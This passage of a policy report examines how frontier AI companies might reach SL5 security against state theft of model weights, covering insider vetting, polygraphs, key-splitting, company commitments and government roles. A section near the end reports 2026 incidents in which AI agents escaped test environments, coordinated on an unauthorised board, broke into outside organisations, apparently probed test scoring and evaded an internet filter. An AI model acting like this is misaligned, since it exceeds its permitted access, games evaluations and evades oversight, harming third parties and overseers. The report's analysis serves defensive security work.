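If agents can repair proofs overnight, researchers could change small pieces of code every day and keep them verified. The rule about which data may leave the enclave would stay the same between experiments, so only the proof would need redoing. This might work for the code that multiplies numbers on the chip. It would work much less well for research into how a model works internally, because researchers constantly want to take new measurements from the weights, and somebody has to decide each time how much a measurement reveals.

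Researchers would also have to accept the slower tools. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verified code is rare: missing tools, cost, and the risk that nobody will adopt it. A researcher facing a deadline has a strong incentive to ask for an exception to use a familiar debugger, and a single exception inside the enclave can bring back thousands of lines of unchecked code.

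## How would the people with access be vetted and watched?

Even if software is perfectly verified, people still have to approve it, hold the encryption keys and replace broken chips. A state can try to recruit those people or get its own agents hired. Companies can check backgrounds and monitor their staff, but they can't see what intelligence agencies know about an applicant, and even government vetting misses spies. The SL5 draft standard therefore also limits what one person can do alone.

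### How a state gets an insider

Nevo lists bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and pressure on the organisation as a whole. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated stealing research ideas through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including hobbyists. Some employees give ideas away in casual conversation or conference talks without anyone recruiting them.

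Recruitment often starts with something harmless. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university. The engineer received $3,500, and Xu later asked him for technical documents. By then the FBI had found out and was working with the engineer. He drew Xu to a meeting in Belgium, where police arrested Xu. An American judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022.

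Xu's network also included Ji Chaoqun, who had come to Chicago as a student. Ji collected background information on engineers and scientists whom the ministry might recruit. He then joined the US Army Reserve through a programme for foreigners with scarce skills, after falsely denying any recent contact with a foreign government. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison in 2023.

A planted candidate may be using someone else's identity. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check. He was a North Korean using a stolen American identity, so the check had covered someone else's past. KnowBe4 noticed only when his work laptop began loading malware.

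States also pressure people through their relatives. In a case that a New York jury decided in 2023, people working for China had flown a man's elderly father to the United States to press the son to return to China. They were not after his employer's secrets, but the same pressure could work on an engineer with access to model weights.

### Linwei Ding and other prosecutions

The best-known AI case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes large numbers of them work together. He pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge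 at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison. The charges didn't involve model weights, and he seems to have been looking for a state to help rather than to have been recruited by one.

Checks at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, because the thefts began three years later. An air-gapped network would have blocked his uploads, and a mantrap should have stopped the badge trick. The draft standard would also have required anyone in a sensitive post to report foreign contacts, second jobs and travel, but Ding hid his start-ups from Google and could have omitted them from those reports.

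Chip companies have had similar cases. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former ASML and NXP engineer to three years in prison for passing chip information to Russia. In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with taking chip secrets from Google and other companies and sending some to Iran. According to prosecutors, one engineer photographed a work computer's screen, which no limit on outgoing network traffic would have prevented.

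### How the US government vets people

A security clearance is the government's decision that it can trust someone with classified information. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, describe up to six steps:

1. An agency sponsors the candidate for a job that needs access to secrets. Only US citizens qualify.
2. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and much else, and usually gives fingerprints.
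3. The agency does a first screening and may grant an interim clearance.
4. Investigators check records and interview the candidate, and, for Top Secret, people who know him.
5. An adjudicator decides whether to trust the candidate, using 13 published guidelines that include foreign influence, money, alcohol and the handling of protected information.
6. The government enrols the person in continuous vetting, which keeps checking records for as long as he holds the job.

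Very few facts disqualify a candidate automatically. Adjudicators weigh the candidate's whole life, so an old debt he is paying off matters much less than a current one he has hidden. Walsh and colleagues explain that debt is a concern partly because it leaves people open to pressure. Hiding drug use or an arrest can hurt a candidate's case more than the drug use or arrest itself.

Walsh and colleagues say a security clearance can take several months or longer. In late 2024, the average for Top Secret was about 250 days, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. That is longer than the six months the SL5 Task Force allows for switching on SL5, so a company would have to start vetting the custodians of its weights before deciding whether it needed them.

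Investigators used to recheck people with Top Secret clearances only about every five years. Under continuous vetting, which replaced that system, automated checks can pick up an arrest or a sudden financial problem within days. They are less likely to notice someone who decides to work for another state but has no debts and breaks no other laws.

### Does the polygraph help?

Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies require a polygraph, or lie detector, test for certain jobs, but most agencies don't use one. The machine records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. These reactions show stress, which has many causes besides lying.

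*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 review by the National Research Council, found that polygraph tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, could tell lies from the truth much better than chance but far from perfectly. Screening employees is harder because the examiner doesn't know what, if anything, the person has done. The council calculated that if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would fail too. The calculation assumed a test that was probably more accurate than real screening.

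With the same error rates, the test would catch a spy 80 per cent of the time and fail 16 per cent of innocent people. If an AI company tested 1,000 staff, one of whom was a spy, about 160 innocent employees would fail, so somebody who failed would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of being the spy. The company would have to investigate about a sixth of its workforce, and there would still be a 20 per cent chance that the spy had passed.

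A more lenient threshold would fail only about four innocent people, but the spy would pass 80 per cent of the time. Repeating the test helps less than one might expect, because a person who is nervous the first time tends to be nervous again. A trained spy may also know how to control the result. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed twice while selling secrets to Moscow.

Polygraphs can still be useful because people sometimes confess when they believe the machine works. This gives an agency a reason to keep using the test, but not to treat a pass as evidence of loyalty.

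### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues propose a private system with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The company assigns a level to every job based on how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems, and reviews the levels every year. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below.

| Level | Vetting | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
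| SenL-1 (ordinary staff) | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | The same |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with references | Telling the company about travel, working under a two-person rule |
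| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same interviews, with checks repeated every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, limits after leaving |

Monitoring also increases with the security level. At the lowest level, the company occasionally checks criminal records and audits accounts, while at the highest it closely watches what custodians do on the most sensitive systems. The security, legal and personnel departments share what they know, because insiders often show warning signs, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues, before they steal anything. If the signs look serious, the company suspends the person's access. Like the polygraph, these signs can flag innocent people, since far more employees quarrel with colleagues than spy. Suspending someone's access during an investigation seems fair only if it doesn't end their career.

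Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest that private companies can feasibly run, but are not sure it is enough for SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, updated in June, calls vetting at the highest levels "an active area of research". It lets companies choose between the five levels and a formal partnership with the government, and says the partnership gives the strongest assurance.

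### What two people can prevent

The draft requires two people to approve important operations, such as copying the weights or using the keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a SenL-5 custodian. The rule exists partly because vetting will miss somebody.

Cryptography can enforce the rule. Imagine that the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and that each custodian knows one other point on the line. A line through a single point could cross the axis at any height, so one custodian alone learns nothing about the key. Any two custodians can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. If the company gives points to five custodians, it can still recover the key after three of them lose theirs, so it doesn't need the kind of separate backup route that RAND's SL5 benchmark rules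 out.

A state that can recruit one custodian may be able to recruit two. Suppose it has recruited two out of 40, and a computer picks a random pair for each operation. The chance that it picks both recruits is 1 in 780, so at ten operations a day they would work together about once every 78 days. If the pairs never change, the chance that the two recruits are partners is only 1 in 39, and otherwise they never work together. However, permanent partners may become friends and stop checking each other's work, and a state that learns who is paired with whom can recruit both members of one pair.

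NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. For rare and very dangerous operations, it seems better to also require three people, so that two insiders recruited by an attacker couldn't carry out the operation by themselves.

### What may a company ask?

The draft calls its disclosure form a "Private SF-86", after the government's standard questionnaire for security clearances. A company that copies the government's process soon faces limits under American employment law, especially in California, where many frontier AI companies are headquartered.

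| Part of government vetting | A private employer in California |
|---|---|
| A lie on the questionnaire is a federal crime | Can usually only refuse to hire or dismiss the person |
| Candidates must report past marijuana use | May not ask most applicants about it |
| Investigators see arrests that led to no conviction | May not ask about most of them |
| Some agencies require a polygraph | Federal law forbids it for nearly all screening |
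| Adjudicators can consult intelligence and border records | Has no access |
| Only citizens qualify | May not generally prefer citizens to permanent residents |

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 lets most private employers request a polygraph test only when they are investigating a specific loss and reasonably suspect the employee. AI companies lose little from this restriction because polygraphs work badly for screening.

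Lack of access to government records is a much greater handicap. A company can buy credit reports and search court files, but it can't find out whether an applicant once met a foreign intelligence officer. In the Xu case, the FBI had information that GE lacked. An employee required to report his travel can leave out a trip, and the company has no border records to check his report against.

Thiergart and colleagues list employee monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question. Since 2023, Californians have been able to ask what personal data their employers hold about them, which could complicate a secret investigation of an employee. Illinois requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints or face scans. That rule is easier to comply with because the employer can make consent a condition of the job.

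Limits on what custodians do after they leave may be the hardest part to enforce. California law voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor, so a custodian could join a rival within days of leaving. The company can still forbid him to reveal secrets, cancel his access and replace any keys he helped to hold, but he would still know how the guards work and which colleagues have money trouble.

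The completed forms would also be dangerous if stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background records on 21.5 million people, including many completed questionnaires. A foreign service that obtained a company's Private SF-86s would learn who there has debts or family abroad. The forms therefore need nearly as much protection as the weights.

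### Nuclear power stations as a precedent

Nevo wants the government to design screening for AI staff with sensitive access. He accepts that this may require exceptions to employment law and names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. American nuclear power stations are mostly private businesses, and most of their workers have no security clearance. Under the Commission's rules, nobody may enter the protected parts of a station unescorted until the operator has checked their identity, work history, credit and references. The rules also require a psychological assessment and a fingerprint-based FBI criminal record check.

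The checks continue after hiring. Supervisors and colleagues must report worrying behaviour, and operators give random drug and alcohol tests, enough each year to cover half the workforce. Operators also share information, so that a worker barred by one station can't simply apply to another.

These rules solve several problems that an AI company would face if it vetted staff on its own. Congress gave the operators access to FBI records, and federal rules require questions that an ordinary employer would hesitate to ask. Foreigners may work at the stations after the operator checks their immigration status. But the rules are mainly for finding people who are unstable, dishonest or likely to commit sabotage, and a well-prepared foreign agent with a clean record could pass. The precedent shows that the law can allow intrusive vetting of a private workforce, but it doesn't show that such vetting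 would stop a top-priority state operation.

### Foreign staff

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures show where people studied, not their citizenship, and many of those who studied in China may since have become Americans. Even so, a company that excluded everyone with close ties to China could lose a large part of its research staff.

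Some of those people would go to a competitor or back to China. In the 1950s the United States held the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen under suspicion for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its missiles. More recently, prosecutors charged Gang Chen of MIT under a government programme against Chinese espionage and dropped the case a year later. Xie and colleagues surveyed Chinese-origin scientists at American universities and reported in 2023 that about 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States.

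The argument on the other side is that a state can put pressure on an engineer through relatives within its reach. Even a loyal engineer may give in if police visit his parents. China also has a law that requires its citizens to support intelligence work. No background check can remove this pressure, because it doesn't depend on anything the engineer has done.

The clearance system only partly addresses the risk from foreign ties. It excludes non-citizens, but Walsh and colleagues stress that it has no blacklist of countries and that dual citizenship alone disqualifies nobody. Adjudicators look at how close each person's foreign ties are. A private company has less freedom to weigh those ties. It may turn down people on temporary visas because of their status, but it may not discriminate by national origin, and a rule against employees with parents in China would come very close to doing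 so. The law makes an exception for security requirements imposed by the government, but an AI company without a government contract can't normally use it. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

Excluding people by nationality would also give false comfort, since states recruit Americans too. It seems better to reserve strict checks on foreign ties for the few people who could copy the weights, and to offer everyone a safe way to report threats against their families. Engineers are more likely to report a threat if they expect help than if they expect to lose their jobs. Nevo proposes clear procedures for AI staff to contact the government when somebody threatens them.

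### How many people should have access?

RAND calls cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights a critical part of defending against insiders. It also protects against outsiders, because a hacker using an employee's stolen login looks the same as the employee.

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy in a year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
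| 1,000 | 63% | over 99% |

The right number of people with access is disputed because limiting access improves security, but researchers work faster when they can examine a model freely. One of RAND's examples for SL3 gives accounts to up to 50 researchers. Staffing also sets a minimum, since keeping two custodians in one room around the clock takes about ten people, allowing for holidays, and each additional site needs its own team.

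A state can concentrate its resources on the members of a very small group, a risk the table leaves out. An operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion could assign 100 people and $100 million to each of ten custodians. A smaller group therefore needs more protection for each member, and it helps if outsiders don't know who the members are.

The dispute is easier to resolve if people can have different levels of access. Hardly any researchers need to be able to copy the weights, and most can work within the weight enclave's limits. A few dozen custodians might then be enough, even at a company with thousands of staff.

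This doesn't work for research ideas, which fit in a person's head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, which means dividing the company's secrets so that few people know all of them. One team might know how the company prepares its training data and another how it designs the network. A spy in either team would learn only half the method, but neither team could easily spot a mistake in the other's work or combine the two ideas into a better one.

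At the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect companies to restrict researchers' travel and communication. They think protecting ideas will probably conflict with productivity more than protecting weights, since the restrictions affect everyone's daily work. A company that restricted all its researchers might lose more ideas to resignations than to spies. It would do better to keep the strictest rules for the few methods that would help a rival most.

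## Why is no AI company thought to meet this level?

SL5 includes many measures that a company competing for staff would be reluctant to adopt, such as restricting researchers' travel and conversation. No leading AI company appears to have claimed that it meets SL5, and people who have studied the question think none is close. Their view is a judgement, because outsiders can't inspect the companies' defences.

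### Who says so, and on what evidence?

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It also thought nobody could use off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its main evidence was interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight in security, and six were information security specialists in government. The experts disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

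Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could allow full use of frontier AI systems while also defending them against a top-priority state operation. He added that the United States would still be years away from having this protection even if its national security depended on it tomorrow.

The most specific estimate comes from *Security*, a talk by SL5 Task Force co-leader Thiergart (2025). She thought most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, while the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. She also said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. She stressed that no company had stated any of this publicly, and her estimate is now more than a year old. But *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, argues that companies'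 security still doesn't match the capabilities of their most advanced internal models.

These verdicts aren't independent of each other. Nevo also led the RAND report, and Thiergart is writing the standard that companies are thought to fall short of. Neither can see measures that a company keeps secret. Still, a company that could credibly claim SL5 would have good reason to tell its government customers, and the companies' own policies don't set SL5 as a goal.

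Outside checks are limited. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement. Outsiders learn most when something goes wrong. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of its AI designs.

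### What do the companies promise?

Anthropic and Google both use RAND's levels in their 2026 policies, and neither recommends anything above SL4. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds a level called 2+, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The table shows what each company recommends for the whole industry.

| What the model can do | Anthropic | Google |
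|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Level 2+ |
| Replace the rare experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | No separate threshold |
| Greatly assist cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Level 2+ |
| Greatly speed up AI research | Roughly SL4 | Level 3 |
| Fully automate AI research | Roughly SL4 | Level 4 |

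Level 2+ is an improvement on SL2. In 2025 Nevo complained that Google planned only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at hacking, but it still thinks higher security is probably not worth the "costs to innovation", partly because defenders could automate too. For a model that could help people make weapons, Google argues that the people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is true, but a state could steal the model and somebody could then leak it to those people.

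Google says the measures for its highest level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Google also follows RAND's goals for each level rather than the measures RAND lists, so "Level 4" wouldn't commit Google to RAND's SL4 benchmark.

Anthropic comes closer to addressing SL5's attackers. Once models can automate AI research, it wants developers to make a strong argument that even users backed by top-tier states won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. Yet it expects security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" to achieve this, and RAND designed SL4 to withstand only routine state operations. Anthropic's goal is easiest to reconcile with SL4 security if the leading states have joined a credible safety agreement, because Anthropic would then no longer count them as threats to each other's weights.

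Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Regardless of what its competitors do, it plans to pursue "moonshot" research projects to find "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". It had launched these projects by April 2026.

Anthropic's existing protections are designed for a much lower level of security. The company promises to maintain or improve on ASL-3, the security standard it put into effect in May 2025. That month it also narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders or any insiders compromised by a state. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but a standard that doesn't cover employees recruited by a state is far below SL5.

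GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's old policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. When Anthropic (2026) dropped that approach in February, it cited RAND's verdict on SL5, by then nearly two years old, to show how hard the highest protections would be for one company. The verdict is a fair argument against a company promising SL5 on its own, but it doesn't show that SL4 is unachievable.

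Nevo wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measure, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. That criticism may be out of date, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was revising its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

### What stands in the way?

Companies can already buy some of the protection they lack. SL5 includes everything in RAND's SL4 benchmark, such as strict lists of permitted software, a ban on unauthorised devices, occasional integrity tests for staff, and compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, planting fake weights as bait, and sweeping rooms for listening devices. The company later said it had implemented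 the standard at reasonable cost.

Gaps remain even in ordinary monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that offline monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Closing these gaps doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

Other measures conflict with the way AI companies make money. According to the same post, Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but broader filters to block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would get Mythos 5's abilities without the filters. To isolate those weights, Anthropic would have to stop selling its best public product.

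Strict security also hampers research. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some thought a company could limit the output of systems that hold the weights with little harm to legitimate use, while others thought this would be both ineffective and very harmful. Thiergart said that dividing up information as strictly as American secret programmes usually do would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers wouldn't agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. RAND's SL4 benchmark also includes vetting investors and putting leak prevention ahead of the organisation's other goals, which is hard for a company that needs to raise billions of dollars.

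Even a company willing to accept all this would have to wait for its suppliers. A company can't make an AI chip resist tampering if the manufacturer hasn't designed it to, and some of the necessary features still have to be invented. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step. Companies can now buy it, but not with the protection against physical attacks that SL5 requires. Thiergart also thought there wasn't time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States.

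Finally, some measures are illegal for a private company. Employment law prohibits parts of government-style vetting, such as polygraph screening, and a company may not hack a foreign intelligence service's computers to learn its plans.

Some of these obstacles are better excuses than others. A company can't change the law or design a new chip in a few months, but it can monitor all its employees on sensitive machines and keep weights off laptops.

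### Why don't companies spend more on security?

AI companies already have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. Nevo gives two reasons why they still invest less than society needs.

One reason is that much of the harm falls on people outside the company. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. Or suppose SL5 costs a company $5 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, and a theft would cost the company $20 billion and everybody else $200 billion. The company has no financial reason to spend $5 billion to avoid an average loss of $2 billion, even though the same spending would prevent an average of $22 billion in harm overall. These figures are invented, but a company has much less financial reason than society to prevent theft whenever a theft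 would hurt others much more than the company.

The other is that competitors may not follow. A company that accepts slower research for better security can fall behind one that doesn't. Its sacrifice may also achieve little for society if a thief can get an equally good model elsewhere.

If three companies with equally good models each had an independent 50 per cent chance of losing their weights to a state over some period, the state would have about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one model. If one company cut its risk to 10 per cent, the state's chance would fall only to about 78 per cent. If all three did so, it would fall to 27 per cent. This is the best argument for the companies' view that the strictest measures need to apply to the whole industry.

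The argument also gives every company a reason to wait. Google allows itself to accept less than its recommended security level if, for instance, its protection is at least as strong as what other companies give similar models. If every company used that rule, none would have to be the first to improve its security.

The case for waiting is also much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a thief couldn't get an equivalent model from anyone else. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. But in such a close race, a company will rarely have that evidence.

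Thiergart suggested rewarding security directly, for example by giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain security level. This could help with both problems, since the company would get some of the benefit it creates for others and wouldn't have to bear the whole burden of moving first.

### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026 several AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped environments meant to contain them. These escapes give outsiders some evidence of how well AI companies control what their machines do, though they weren't thefts of weights by a state.

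The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

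Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The delay is worrying because a company that doesn't promptly notice its own agents attacking another company might also miss a thief sending data out.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

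The incidents are weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal the weights. The agents started inside the companies' systems, while a foreign spy would first have to get in. Companies may also guard the machines that store weights much more carefully than their test environments. And a network with no physical connection to the internet would have stopped the agents from reaching outside organisations, even if the software was badly configured. The incidents are better evidence that isolation by software settings can fail without anyone noticing in time.

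Both companies paused some work in response. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's changes weren't enough. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter meant to block internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, covering training, testing and other work in which they use tools. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause shows that an AI company will stop valuable work for security reasons after an embarrassing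 failure, but SL5 would require companies to accept similar disruption before anything had gone wrong.

In September, Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. If those evaluators are allowed to examine how the weights are protected and publish what they find, future estimates can rely less on interviews and guesswork.

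## Which protections could only a government supply?

Outside evaluators may find weaknesses that a company cannot fix. Governments have secret records, technology and legal powers that no AI company can buy. They could lend some of these with few conditions, but to get others, a company would probably have to work under a classified contract or move its weights to a government site.

### What a company can't get by itself

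A company can't grant security clearances or look up applicants in intelligence files. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests a lighter alternative to clearances, with the government helping to screen AI staff much as it already screens transport workers. A company would learn more from this than from its own checks, but less than from a full clearance investigation.

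Secret sources can also give warning of an attack. An agency that has recruited a foreign intelligence officer may learn which AI company the officer's service plans to attack, and how. Passing this on could expose the officer, so the agency can either give a few of the company's staff clearance to read the report or write a "tearline", a version that leaves out how the agency knows. Experts told Mitch and colleagues that what the government shares is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies have to deal with too many agencies.

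Companies also withhold information from the government. IAPS reports that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of its 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign state. An intelligence agency would have been better able to check whether this was true.

For classified information, the US National Security Agency (NSA) approves encryption devices, controls who may have them and supplies keys. Companies can already use AES-256, a public cipher that the agency allows for Top Secret material. But they can't get the agency's own device testing or its protected supply of keys. These would help most on long-distance links between data centres, where commercial encryptors may not be enough, according to the SL5 draft standard.

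The military has anti-tamper technology to stop an enemy from copying captured weapons. Nevo wants agencies to license or release more of it to chip makers, along with technology for controlling emissions, but acknowledges that the government has held some of it back as too sensitive. That caution is understandable, because once a protection is in hundreds of thousands of commercial chips, a foreign intelligence service can buy one and take it apart. The technology would therefore have to work even against someone who knows its design.

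Nevo also wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins and deception. Some exercises would start with an employee's login, to imitate an insider. Commercial testers can do much of this, but they don't have a state's stock of zero-days. The agencies may not want to use theirs, because a company that discovers a zero-day during an exercise will want the vendor to fix it, and the agency would lose a tool for spying. If the agencies hold back their best tools, a company that passes may still be vulnerable to a state that uses its own.

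A company can hire armed guards, but it can't call out soldiers and generally may not jam or shoot down a drone. A foreign state would risk war by sending an armed team into the United States, so it would surely prefer to steal the weights secretly there. Armed protection matters more for data centres abroad.

Finally, a government can punish the thief by arresting agents, imposing sanctions or retaliating in secret. In autumn 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* notes that the White House's AI chief, Jay Clayton, cited the case without saying that a state was involved. The threat of punishment probably deters theft less than it deters sabotage, because most states spy and expect others to, and a state that has copied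 the weights keeps them even if it is punished.

### Who would hold the weights?

How much of this help a company gets depends partly on the legal arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who accredits security | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory partnership | The company | Nobody, or an auditor the company chooses | Existing agency powers and the company's consent |
| Classified contract | The company or a cleared contractor, for the government's copy | The agency responsible for the contract or site | The contract and the rules for cleared contractors |
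| Government-owned, company-run site | The government has the building, the company runs the system | The department that owns the site | Existing law for nuclear work, probably a new law for AI |
| Compulsory standard | The company | A regulator | A new law |

An advisory partnership is the easiest to start. The company keeps control, and agencies provide warnings, tests and advice. Mitch and colleagues expect it to improve security only in certain areas and only at companies that choose to take part.

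A classified contract brings the company under binding rules. The company first needs a facility clearance, which it can't request for itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and officials check whether foreigners own or control the company. A company can also use somebody else's cleared building. In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) describes a partnership between CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Leidos, a large defence contractor. They plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centres accredited as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). These rules protect only the copy of the weights in the classified building.

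Mitch and colleagues also outline a purchasing scheme that would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data. If the government adopted the scheme today, it would have to stop using frontier models on its classified networks or grant exceptions, because no company is thought to meet SL5.

At most US national laboratories, including Los Alamos, the government owns the site and a contractor employs the scientists. The Department of Energy sets the security rules and inspects the contractor. At the nuclear weapons laboratories, it relies on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret as soon as somebody creates it. The act also lets the laboratories' guards carry weapons and make arrests.

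No such law covers AI weights. Under the general rules, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a model that a company trained with its own money. A contract could change that for one model, but covering all frontier models would probably take an act of Congress. If the weights were secret the way bomb designs are, everyone who worked with them would need a clearance, and the company might not be able to sell the model.

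Congress could instead set a compulsory standard and leave the weights with the companies. Mitch and colleagues think this would provide the most security of the options they compare, but would also cost industry the most. In their example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow daily, up to a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the cap would be $1 billion, which could well be less than the cost of meeting SL5. The regulator's power to suspend the company's operations would therefore matter more than the fines.

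### Nevo's proposal

Nevo favours the national laboratory model and proposes three steps towards it. First, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. They would look at existing sites the government could convert, detailed building requirements and the necessary legal powers.

Second, the Pentagon or the Department of Energy would build small pilot sites that run models but don't do large-scale training. Staff could learn there, and engineers could test individual parts of SL5 while government users did real work. The sites could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer realised only after training how dangerous a theft would be.

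Third, the government and companies would together build full-scale facilities for "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them.

The cost is a rough figure without a breakdown, and much of it would presumably go on computers rather than security. At $30,000 each, 200,000 AI chips cost $6 billion before construction costs. An ordinary data centre would need those chips too, so the extra cost of SL5 should be well below the total.

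Nevo presents the programme as a way for the government to develop the means to protect a model without deciding in advance to use them, so that the programme wouldn't in itself slow down AI research. That seems right for the study and the pilot sites, but it is harder to believe of the third step, because a government that has spent tens of billions on a facility will want companies to use it.

### What has the United States done?

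The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It said data centres running AI for the military and intelligence agencies must resist attacks by the most capable states, which is close to the aim of SL5.

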